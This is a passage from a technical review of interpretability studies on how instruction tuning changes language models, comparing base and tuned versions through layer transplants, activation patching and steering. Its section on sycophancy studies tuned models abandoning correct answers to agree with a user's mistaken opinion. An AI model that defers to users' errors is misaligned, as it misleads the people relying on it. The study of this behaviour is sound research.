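| Base networks into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

In all five pairs, putting the tuned model's late feed-forward networks into the base model made it settle later, and putting the base model's into the tuned model made it settle earlier. The size of the effect varied. The late tuned networks raised the gap by 0.115 nats in Mistral 7B and by 0.609 in Gemma 3 4B. The transplants did not include a sixth model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because it sends different tokens through different feed-forward networks, which makes swaps harder to interpret.

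To test whether any large disturbance near the output could delay a prediction, Zhou replaced the transplant's effect on the residual stream with matched random changes. These raised the gap by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real transplant in the same experiment.

However, the late window contains the layers where the gap was measured, so a late transplant changes them directly. An early transplant can affect them only through the layers in between, which may partly undo its effect. The experiment's design therefore biases the table's comparison somewhat towards the late window.

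A second run with six different windows gave weaker results. Moving the late tuned networks into the base model raised the gap over the last fifth by only 0.070 nats, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.189. Moving the late base networks into the tuned model still had a clear effect, reducing the gap by 0.625 nats. But base networks also reduced the gap when placed just before the late window, by 0.384 nats, or in a short window at the very end, by 0.347. The late networks help to delay the point where the tuned model settles on a prediction, but there is no sharp boundary between them and the other layers that contribute, and the second run gives little evidence that they can produce the delay by themselves.

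Zhou also had one hybrid write full answers. It combined the tuned Gemma 3 4B, chosen because its late effects were large, with the base model's late feed-forward networks. In blind comparisons, the unmodified tuned model won on 94.7% of 225 prompts that tested its manner as an assistant, and on 93.3% of 75 prompts about safety or format. The hybrid followed format instructions 41% of the time, against 57% for the tuned model. Its scores on exam questions and reasoning problems changed little, though these tests had only 60 and 40 items. Replacing the early networks instead left the quality of the assistant's manner unchanged. In this one model, the late networks are therefore necessary for much of the assistant behaviour. The replaced late networks covered 14 of the 34 layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the last one.

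### The effect of the chat template

Part of the convergence gap comes from the chat template. To measure how much, Zhou had the tuned models write one answer per prompt and then replayed the same tokens through three set-ups: the base model on plain text, the tuned model with its template and the tuned model without it. Across four model pairs, the late gap was larger in the tuned model than in the base model by 1.181 nats with the template and 0.549 nats without it. The template accounted for slightly more than half of the difference.

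The differences also depend on the text being read. When the base models wrote the answers, the differences fell to 0.610 nats with the template and 0.429 without. After matching for final confidence, they were only 0.025 and 0.012 nats, with intervals that included zero. The matching was less exact in this run, so Zhou treats it as a weaker test. Still, the result suggests that the delay varies with the input, and that tuned models settle later mainly on the kind of text they would write themselves.

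### Four combinations of early and late layers

The feed-forward transplants show that the late layers matter, but not whether they depend on the tuned model's earlier computation. *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout* (Zhou, 2026) tests this by combining the earlier layers of each model with the later layers of the other. The paper comes from the same project as *Same Targets, Different Computation*.

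Both models receive the same plain prompt and always pick the most likely token, until they disagree. After the question "What causes the seasons?", for example, the base version of OLMo 2 7B chose "axis" at a point where the tuned version chose "tilt". At this first disagreement, the upstream state $U$ can come from either model and so can the late layers $L$, which make up roughly the last 40% of the stack. Each of the four combinations gets a score:

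$$Y(U,L) = z_{\text{tuned token}} - z_{\text{base token}}$$

The experiments measure the logit of the token the tuned model prefers minus the logit of the token the base model prefers. All four combinations use the same final normalisation and unembedding, so those steps can't cause a difference between them.

Replacing the base model's late layers with tuned ones has one effect on the base model's upstream state and another on the tuned model's:

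$$E_{\text{base}} = Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

$$E_{\text{tuned}} = Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

The interaction is the difference between them:

$$I = E_{\text{tuned}} - E_{\text{base}}$$

The interaction would be exactly zero if tuning had changed nothing before the late layers, because the two upstream states would be identical. It would also be zero, apart from the effect of normalisation, if tuning had changed earlier layers but had only added a fixed vector in the late layers. For a given pair of tokens, that vector would add the same amount to the score whichever upstream state the late layers received.

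Zhou ran the test on five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using up to 600 prompts per pair. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.759 logits on the base model's state and 2.439 on the tuned model's state. They therefore multiplied the odds of the tuned token over its rival by about 2 on the base state and about 11 on the tuned state. The interaction, which is the difference between the two logit gains, averaged 1.680 logits. It was positive in every pair, from 1.253 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.534 in Mistral 7B.

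The total change from the base model to the tuned model was 4.991 logits, so the fourth combination's score can be calculated from the other three. The table gives all four scores relative to the base model.

| Upstream state | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| From the base model | 0 | +0.759 |
| From the tuned model | +2.552 | +4.991 |

Feeding the tuned model's upstream state into the base model's late layers produces 51% of the total change. Feeding the base model's upstream state into the tuned late layers produces 15%, and the other 34% appears only when both the state and the late layers are tuned. Normalisation could create some interaction even if the late change were a fixed vector. But it can't explain why the base model's own late layers favour the tuned token once they receive the tuned state, so something important must have changed before the late layers.

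Transplanting only the late feed-forward networks into the base model had an even smaller effect, raising the score of the tuned token by 0.004 logits. In the convergence-gap experiment, a similar transplant delayed the base model's prediction by 0.34 nats. The late networks can therefore change how long a prediction takes to settle while hardly moving it towards the tuned model's choice.

The dependence on earlier layers extends to the final layer. In the four smaller pairs, the interaction for the last three blocks was 52% of that for the whole late window, and for the last block alone it was 23%, or about 0.4 logits. The final layer's contribution therefore varies with the state that enters it, which is inconsistent with a constant shift there.

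Zhou traced part of the interaction to features, using crosscoders trained on the feed-forward outputs of the last two or three layers. In the three model pairs with good enough crosscoders, the 200 most influential features accounted for 26% to 48% of the interaction in those layers. Removing random features did not reduce it. Earlier layers also affected these features. Giving the hybrid the tuned model's middle-layer computation recovered 1.71 logits, of which 0.13 passed through the 200 features. Most of the route from the earlier layers to the output is still unexplained.

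The test provides weaker evidence about whether tuning affects different behaviours differently. Half of the prompts were conversational, a quarter concerned format and a quarter safety, but the averages pool them. Suppose tuning added the same vector at layer 10 for every prompt and trained the late layers to respond to it. The interaction would be large even though the early change was the same for every kind of prompt. A positive interaction is therefore evidence against a self-contained change in the late layers, but it doesn't show whether the earlier change differs between behaviours.

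### A mathematics model whose late layers work alone

Not all fine-tuning creates this dependence. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on math problems and their solutions. Zhou compared it with instruction-tuned models built on the same base, including Meta's own and three successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented model. The table gives the effect, in logits, of each model's late layers.

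| Fine-tuned model | Prompts | On the base state | On its own state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | instructions and format | 1.018 | 2.070 | +1.053 |
| Tulu 3, example dialogues only | instructions and format | 0.608 | 0.895 | +0.287 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | instructions and format | 1.065 | 2.196 | +1.131 |
| Tulu 3, final | instructions and format | 1.041 | 2.407 | +1.365 |
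| OpenMath2 | instructions and format | 1.411 | 1.052 | −0.358 |
| OpenMath2 | mathematics | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |

OpenMath2's late layers work at least as well on the base model's state as on OpenMath2's own. Zhou's interpretation is that the base model's earlier layers may already do most of the necessary mathematical processing, so fine-tuning mainly has to change how the late layers use it. Following instructions may instead require the earlier layers to register what kind of response the prompt calls for. The topic of the prompts doesn't explain why OpenMath2 differs from the instruction-tuned models, because even on mathematics prompts those models had an average interaction of 1.670.

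This comparison makes the main result more convincing because it shows that the test can detect a late change that works without tuned earlier layers, and that instruction tuning did not produce one in these models. OpenMath2 is not an example of a constant shift, though, because the 13 layers in its late window can process different problems differently and still work with the base model's states.

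Two further controls are harder to interpret. Zhou continued the base model's ordinary next-token training on computer code and on biomedical text. On the main set of prompts, the interactions were close to zero, at −0.002 and 0.018 logits. But this training reduced the error on each subject by less than 5%, so the models may have changed too little to produce a larger interaction. On biomedical prompts, however, the biomedical model's interaction was 0.283 logits.

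The interaction grew during instruction tuning. At the points where Tulu 3's base and final models first disagreed, it reached 29% of its final size after training on example dialogues and 84% after preference training. The corresponding figures for OLMo 2 7B were 40% and 85%. Each stage builds on the one before, and the token pairs come from the final model, so the percentages don't show what preference training would do by itself.

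### Preference tuning and the middle layers

A smaller experiment places the effect of tuning in the middle of the network. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers numbered 0 to 15. The test used 80 prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, each with one answer that people preferred, $y^+$, and one that they rejected, $y^-$. For each prompt, the model's preference is

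$$M = \log p(y^+\,|\,x) - \log p(y^-\,|\,x)$$

Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations at a single layer with the tuned model's and recorded the change in $M$. The preference for the chosen answers rose most when the replaced activations were in the middle layers, especially around layer 8. Replacing those in early or late layers had little effect. Mixing the two models' activations in different proportions raised the preference gradually. Substituting random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect.

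Chaudhury then reduced the tuned activations to their four strongest directions. Patching these in had nearly the same effect (161.6) as patching in the full activations (160.3). If this holds up, the tuned middle-layer state affects preference through a few directions. That wouldn't show that tuning added a constant vector, because an activation's components along those directions can vary with the prompt.

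There are several reasons for caution. According to the method description, the tuned model came from supervised fine-tuning, but the figures label it as a product of direct preference optimisation. The text gives the share of variance in the four directions as about 15%, but the table, which is for layer 9, gives 0.986. In a regression, layer 8 was the only layer where the distance between the models' activations predicted the gain in preference, but the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger distances went with smaller gains. The measure $M$ also adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer without correcting for length, so long answers can dominate it.

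The weak effect in the late layers is also puzzling. Replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer gives the base model the tuned model's final vectors, so its predictions should be almost the same as the tuned model's. A small effect there would mean that the tuned model hardly favours the preferred answers more than the base model does. A larger effect at layer 8 would then exceed the tuned model's own preference, which suggests that it results from combining the two models and doesn't reflect how the tuned model behaves on its own.

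Chaudhury's middle-layer patch resembles Zhou's combination of a tuned upstream state with base late layers, and both moved the output towards the tuned model's. In the reverse direction, putting base activations into the tuned model had a minimal effect in Chaudhury's test, but Zhou's means imply a drop of 4.23 logits when the tuned late layers receive the base state. The experiments used different models and outcomes, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. A role for the middle layers would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that training middle blocks often worked best, but with one small model and 80 prompts, the study can't establish that role for instruction tuning in general.

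### Whether hybrid models are too unnatural

In a hybrid, the late layers receive a state that their own model's earlier layers would not have produced. If the tuned late layers have little effect when given the base model's state, this may be because the mismatch disrupts them rather than because they need particular information from the tuned model. This objection applies to every experiment in this section, but most strongly to the interaction, which depends on two hybrids.

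A complete breakdown can't explain Zhou's results. If crossing the models destroyed the computation, neither hybrid would favour either token, and both would score about zero. But in the table of four combinations, the hybrids differ by about 1.8 logits, and the one with the tuned upstream state is closer to the tuned model. Partial damage is harder to exclude, and Zhou ran several checks for it:

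- The two unmixed combinations reproduced the original models' outputs exactly, so the patching code itself introduced no error.
- Moving the upstream state gradually from the base model's to the tuned model's increased the effect smoothly, with no sign of a sudden failure.
- Scrambling the difference between the two states, while keeping its size, gave an effect 31% as large as the real one.
- When the models continued from text that one of them had written, later disagreements gave interactions of about 1.5 logits, whether the writer was the base or the tuned model.

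The scrambling check only partly supports Zhou's interpretation. Most of the interaction depends on the specific change that tuning made to the state, but a disturbance of the same size without that structure still reproduces almost a third of it. So 1.680 logits is probably a somewhat high estimate of the part that depends on information from the tuned model.

The size of the interaction also depends on where it is measured. At randomly chosen disagreements later in the answers, it was 56% as large as at the first one, so the first disagreement gives a larger figure than a typical one would. Before the models had diverged, the interaction for the token pair on which they would later disagree was 3% as large as at the first disagreement, so swapping layers between the models doesn't favour the tuned token regardless of context.

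The interaction could also be positive for a reason unrelated to instruction following. If tuning had rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the late layers to match, the tuned late layers would work poorly on the base model's state even though it contained the same information. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou controlled for this by using a rotation to align the two models' states. The interaction was 1.609 logits before alignment and 1.615 after, so a simple change of coordinates doesn't explain why the late layers depend on the earlier ones. That dependence is still evidence against a self-contained late change.

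As a different safeguard, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested them on judging statements about assorted facts, which the base and fine-tuned models did equally well. If stitching damaged the models in general, they should do worse on this task too. Laubrock also reports how much of the difference between two checkpoints each exchange transfers. A share below 0% or above 100% means that the hybrid scores outside the range between the two original models, a warning sign that a single average could hide.

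Exchanging text avoids unnatural activations, because a model can read another model's writing as ordinary input. Dalton (2026) did this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Each checkpoint wrote out its working for addition problems, then gave final answers based on its own working and, separately, on the others'. All three checkpoints gave more correct answers when they read the final checkpoint's working, and they did about equally well when given the same working. The later training had mainly improved what the model wrote, not how well it used what it read. The method can't show which layers were responsible, but it shows that a difference between two models can lie in the text they have already produced.

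Dalton had less success intervening on activations. Simple classifiers could detect from the activations whether a digit had to be carried, but patching activations from one problem into another never produced the full answer that a changed carry should give in any of 64 test pairs. These patches stayed within one model, so combining layers from two models did not cause the failure. When a patch has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position, which is also a reason for caution about Chaudhury's weak results in early and late layers.

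### Independent evidence

Most of this evidence comes from single-author preprints: Zhou's two papers and those by Chaudhury, Laubrock and Dalton. Zhou's papers use mostly the same models, so they don't independently confirm each other. The confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of models, and five model pairs are a small sample. Zhou has released the code and summary data, so a replication of the four-cell test would be fairly easy to start.

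None of the other studies here repeats that test, but some support its general conclusion. Zhou cites Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), who also found that late processing of instructions depends on earlier layers. Laubrock, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged the stored states that later tokens read through attention, and found that fine-tuned behaviour transferred mainly through the positions of the system prompt and the chat template.

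Laubrock's own stitching experiments come closest to an independent test, because they join the early layers of one checkpoint to the late layers of another in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Supervised fine-tuning made both models worse at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. The same fine-tuning made both models better at judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but this change came from the middle layers, so neither effect came mainly from the final layer.

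## Studies that trace single behaviours through tuning

Zhou's layer-swapping experiments pooled conversation, format and safety prompts. Other researchers have followed one behaviour at a time from the base model to the tuned one, which shows more directly whether tuning changed different behaviours in different ways, and at what depth.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

A model is sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* studies this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. Each question comes in a plain version and in a version where the user suggests a wrong answer, such as "I believe the answer is (B)." The researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly in the plain version, even with the options reordered,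 but got wrong once the user stated an opinion. These made up 32.8% of the questions the model reliably knew.

They then patched attention heads, the units within a layer's attention that each draw information from earlier tokens independently. They replaced one head's output at the last token of the opinion prompt with its output from the plain prompt, and measured how much of the original answer this restored:

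$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If $\Delta$ is 4 for the plain prompt and −2 for the opinion prompt, and patching one head raises $\Delta$ from −2 to −1.4, that head has an effect of 0.1.

As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion. The swap changed the correct letter, so patching revealed the heads that retrieve an answer whether or not the prompt contains an opinion. These heads were mostly in layers 17 to 31. A separate group in layers 0 to 16 had an effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these early heads together cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

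The same analysis of the base model gave these results:

| Attention heads | Top ten heads shared by both models | Correlation of effects | Slope, tuned against base | Average effect of the ten strongest, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 7 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.051 / 0.116 |
| Late, retrieving the answer | 9 | 0.96 | 1.01 | about 0.12 / about 0.12 |

Both groups of heads already exist in the base model. Tuning left the late heads almost unchanged and made the early ones more influential, the reverse of what a change at the final layer would produce. A constant shift at the final layer would add the same amount to $\Delta$ in all three runs. Apart from the effect of normalisation, it would cancel out of the formula and leave every head's score unchanged. The early heads also matter only when someone has stated an opinion, so strengthening them affects only some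 prompts.

The doubling from 0.051 to 0.116 probably overstates the change. The ten early heads are those with the largest effects in the tuned model, so the selection favours heads whose effects happened to be high there. The slope, which uses all the early heads, suggests a smaller increase. Each score is also a share of a gap, so it can rise just because the gap shrinks. If an opinion lowered $\Delta$ by 12 in the base model and by 6 in the tuned one, a head that contributed 0.6 in both would score 0.05 and 0.1.

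A head's score may be higher because the head writes a stronger signal or because later layers respond more to the same signal. The experiment therefore shows where the opinion enters the computation but not which weights tuning changed.

The base model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are, so the wording was changed to the bare statement "The answer is (B)" for the comparison in both models. A base model that repeats this statement is not necessarily deferring to anyone, because repeating an earlier sentence is an ordinary way to continue a text. At least in the tuned model, the early heads do more than copy, since eight of the top ten were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

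Only four of the ten heads were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". In that case, other heads suppressed the model's original answer. Sycophancy therefore has at least two mechanisms. The base-model comparison covers only the mechanism for stated opinions, and only in one pair of models.

### Moral framing

A model may judge the same event differently depending on how a text describes it. For example, a soldier who frees a prisoner could appear merciful in one version and disloyal in another. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B to find where in the network such framing begins to influence the judgement.

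A linear classifier could recognise the framing from the base model's activations, but this representation had a causal effect on the judgement only in the tuned model. At the same layer, the tuned model's representation of framing was 8.4 times as closely aligned as the base model's with the readout that produces the judgement. Konrad and colleagues conclude that tuning changed how the model uses an existing representation.

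A constant shift can't explain this rise in alignment, because it would leave both directions unchanged. But the ratio doesn't show how closely the directions aligned after tuning, since an 8.4-fold increase in cosine similarity could be from 0.01 to 0.084 or from 0.1 to 0.84.

*Shingeki no Features* tests Gemma 3 4B on 40 dilemmas from the manga *Attack on Titan*, each written in sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions with the same logical structure. The directions for framing and judgement were unrelated through the first 65% of the layers, then partly aligned at layer 23 of 34, where a gap of 20 logits opened between verdicts. Probes could still detect the framing with up to 80% accuracy after controlling for writing style. However, adding the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap, so a single direction accounts for little of the effect.

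*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studies 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and identifies a small set of directions that they use for moral endorsement. These directions are already present in base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshapes them, but later preference training does not. In Zhou's experiments, by contrast, the dependence of late layers on earlier ones grew most during preference training.

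*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures the effects of attention heads on pairs of moral prompts in seven base models and their tuned versions. The change in total effect after tuning ranged from −48% in Llama-3.2-1B to +20% in Qwen2.5-14B, but each head's share of the total changed little. A uniform change at the output could produce this result. For example, if tuning only halved all of a model's logits, making it less confident, every head's effect would halve and the shares would stay the same. The sycophancy heads don't fit that explanation, because the early ones gained influence and the late ones did not.

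### Explaining by analogy

Xu examined the stylistic use of analogies in explanations in seven pairs of base and tuned models. For each of 600 topics, one prompt asked for a technical explanation and another for an analogy. Each model's "analogy vector" was the average difference between its activations at the last token of the two prompts. Xu then added this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered a neutral request. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the quality of the analogy, fluency and whether it addressed the question. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings at each model's best layer, and the highest cosine similarities between the base and tuned models' vectors.

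| Models | Base, steered | Tuned, steered | Similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 1.36 to 1.88 | 3.52 to 3.90 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 2.35 | 3.12 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 2.57 to 3.05 | 3.14 to 3.23 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

Xu concludes that the direction exists in every base model but influences the answer only to the extent that the model has seen instruction data, which Qwen-2.5's pretraining included and Gemma-2's did not. Llama-3.1 fits this explanation poorly, because its base model scored well above Gemma's even though Xu lists both models' pretraining as plain next-token prediction.

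The scores also reflect much more than the vector's effect. On the main test prompts, the tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 3.22 without steering and 3.94 with it, so most of its lead over the base model does not come from the vector. The Gemma base models scored only about 1.2 for addressing the question, which would limit the harmonic mean to about 2.4 even with perfect marks for analogy and fluency. A fairer comparison would use the improvement in the analogy rating alone.

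Controls show that the analogy vector does affect the analogy rating in the tuned Gemma-2-9B. Random vectors of the same length left the rating at about 3.22, while subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that invite analogies lowered it from 3.22 to 2.41.

Xu's second measure is a KL divergence, but it differs from the divergence between a base and a tuned model. For a model $m$, with the analogy vector $v$ added at layer $\ell$ with strength $\alpha$, the steering divergence is

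$$D_{\text{steering}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_m(\cdot\,|\,x,\,h_\ell + \alpha v)\,\|\,p_m(\cdot\,|\,x,\,h_\ell)\big)$$

The measurement compares a single model with itself to find how sensitive its output is to one direction. This sensitivity could be zero before and after tuning even if tuning had completely changed the model's answers, or large and equal in both versions if tuning had changed nothing.

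The steering divergence peaked at between 0.086 and 0.100 in the tuned Gemma models and never exceeded 0.018 in their base versions. This fits the idea that tuning gave the direction more influence. But in the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, the divergence peaked at only 0.004. Xu takes the low values in the base Gemma models as a sign that the direction is unused, and the even lower value in Qwen as a sign that the model already uses it. A low divergence alone therefore can't show whether a model uses the direction. The steering vectors may also differ in length between models, which would change the divergence even if each unit of length had the same effect.

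In the tuned models, steering worked best between about one third and two thirds of the way through the layers, so the direction affects the output through many later layers. Tuning also seems to have changed the direction in Gemma. A constant shift would have left the direction unchanged, with a similarity of 1, although differences in prompt format could explain some of the drop below 1.

### Working out who leaves

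Tuning can also make a model worse at a task. *Encoded but Not Decoded* uses 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. Half are like "John promised Mary to leave", in which John leaves, and half are like "John told Mary to leave", in which Mary leaves. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on questions about the "promised" type fell from 71% in the base version to 25% in the tuned one, while its accuracy on the "told" type rose from 38% to 58%. Both changes would occur if tuning had made the model more inclined to name the nearer person, whatever the verb.

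The researchers tested where the model uses this information by copying activations from one sentence into another within the same model. They patched the positions of both names and the second verb, one layer at a time. To control for the disruption that patching causes, they measured how often patches from correctly answered sentences corrected a wrong answer, and subtracted the rate for patches from wrongly answered sentences. The table covers questions of the "promised" type.

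| Model | Layer where a probe reads the answer best | Layer where patching works best | Net repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 24% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, tuned | 16 | 26 | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 17 | 27 | 19% |

Within each tuned model, patching worked best ten layers after the layer where the probe was most accurate. In the base models, the two layers were close together. Only Qwen3-0.6B allows a comparison before and after tuning. In that 28-layer model, the best layer for patching moved six to eight layers later, from 18–20 to 26.

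Tuning's effect looks most like a late change for this behaviour, since layer 26 is close to the output. However, patches at layer 20 that repaired answers in the base model no longer did so in the tuned model (−5%). Adding the same vector to every prompt's final state would not have changed where patching works, so the effect isn't a constant shift.

The evidence is weak. The Qwen base model answered only 7 of its 24 "promised" sentences wrongly, so there were few errors to correct. The search also began at the layer where each probe worked best, so it could not have found an effective earlier layer. In the small models, the probes did poorly on verbs that weren't in their training data, so they may have been detecting the word "promised" rather than who leaves.

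### Choosing a tool

An assistant calls a software tool, such as one that checks the weather or sends emails, by writing the tool's name. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations just before the model writes that name, over a few requests that need the same tool. They predicted the tool for a new request by finding the average closest in angle to its activations. To steer the model from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages at the last layer. The steering column counts successes out of 60 trials with five tools.

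| Model | Writes the correct tool, base / tuned | Tool readable from activations, base / tuned | Steering succeeds, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% / 92% | 75% / 74% | 46 / 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% / 95% | 61% / 66% | 54 / 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% / 90% | 82% / 53% | 45 / 58 |

The activations that appear to encode the base models' choice of a tool they cannot name may reflect only the topic of the request, such as the weather. A small text encoder given only the request identified the tool with 81% accuracy.

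Steering is better evidence, and it already worked in most trials in these base models. On a simpler list of 15 tools, with the prompt ending just before the tool's name, the base Llama chose the right tool for 13 of 15 requests without steering. So at least part of the connection between request and tool name existed before tuning. Base models also differ. Qwen 3 4B wrote correct calls 58% of the time on the harder benchmark, and 80% when the prompt supplied the opening of the call. Supplying the opening did not improve Gemma's results.

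After tuning, the steering directions at the last layer aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly with the unembedding's direction for the target tool's name as they did in the base models. Wu and colleagues also tested whether steering merely raises the score of that name. In three tuned models, they removed the part of each steering direction that lay along the output directions of all 15 tools. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 switches still worked. At the middle layers where steering most outperformed directly raising the score, 92% to 100% still worked. Part of the tool choice therefore happens well before the output. Wu and colleagues didn't run the same test on base models, so it isn't clear how much tuning contributed.

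A comparison of Gemma 3 4B's base and tuned versions is more informative about depth. With the same plain prompt for both, averages from either model could classify the other's activations in the middle layers, keeping 78% to 93% of the accuracy. At the last layer, the tuned model's averages classified the base model's activations with only 31% accuracy, compared with 57% for the base model's own averages and 20% by chance. The two versions therefore differ most at the last layer. A constant shift might explain this, because adding the same vector to every average changes the angles between them. Subtracting each model's overall average before the comparison would test this.

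### Two accounts of what tuning adds

Tuning might connect a representation that the base model already has to its output, or it might strengthen a signal that already reaches the output. A simple product separates the two ideas:

$$\text{effect on the answer} \approx \text{strength} \times \text{coupling}$$

Strength is how much a representation differs between prompts, such as those with and without a stated opinion. Coupling is how much each unit of that difference moves the logits through the remaining layers. If the strength is 2 and the coupling is 0, a tenfold increase in strength has no effect, while raising the coupling to 0.5 moves the answer by 1 logit. If the coupling is already 0.5, doubling the strength doubles the effect.

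| Behaviour | Before tuning | Difference after tuning | Depth | Better account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Opinion heads already affect answers | Their effect grows | Layers 0–16 of 32 | Strengthening |
| Moral framing | Readable but without effect | Aligned with the judgement | Around layer 23 of 34 | Connection |
| Analogies, Gemma-2 | Present, little effect | Direction changes and affects answers | Middle layers | Mostly connection |
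| Analogies, Qwen-2.5 | Already usable | Small | Middle layers | Neither needed |
| Who leaves | Readable and usable at about the same layer | Usable only later | From layers 18–20 to 26 of 28 | Neither |
| Choice of tool | Readable, often steerable | Closer to the output directions | Last layer | Connection, partly in place before |

Moral framing is the clearest case for tuning connecting a signal to behaviour, because strengthening the signal would not have helped if the base model did not use it. Sycophancy fits strengthening better, as does the finding by Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuned models track entities with largely the same components as their base model. But patching a head measures the product of its signal's strength and how strongly later layers respond to it, so the sycophancy result could also come from later layers responding more to an unchanged opinion signal. Copying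 the base model's opinion-head outputs into the tuned model would help to separate these explanations. If sycophancy then fell to the base model's level, the heads' own output would be responsible.

In Gemma 3 4B, about a third of the network lies above layer 23, and tuning could have changed the connection anywhere in that third, not necessarily at the final layer. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a constant shift at the final layer would produce neither kind of change.

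### How far the behaviours can be compared

Most of these studies use different models, which could explain some of the contrast between behaviours. Comparing behaviours within one pair of base and tuned models removes that difference. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the representation of moral framing had no effect on judgements, while the direction for a tool redirected 46 of 60 calls. In Llama-3.1-8B, tuning made the opinion heads more influential and left the answer heads unchanged. These results suggest that the behaviours were in different states before tuning and needed different amounts of change.

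The studies also use different interventions, which matters most for findings of "no effect". In the syntax study, adding the probe's direction to the tuned Qwen3-0.6B changed no answers at any strength, but patching whole activations at layer 26 corrected many. A direction that appears unused under one intervention may therefore be part of a representation the model uses. To show that moral framing has no effect in a base model while opinions do, researchers would need to apply the same intervention to both.

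Prompt format can matter as much as the choice of model. When Wu and colleagues gave each version of Gemma its own template, averages from one version were much less accurate for reading the other than when both shared a prompt. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which compares moral choices before and after tuning, controls for prompt format by giving both versions the same scenario, list of options and opening words, with no chat template. It also averages over eight orders of the options. It excludes cases in which the option letters together receive less than half of the probability, so that a base model that ignores the question isn't counted as having made a different choice.
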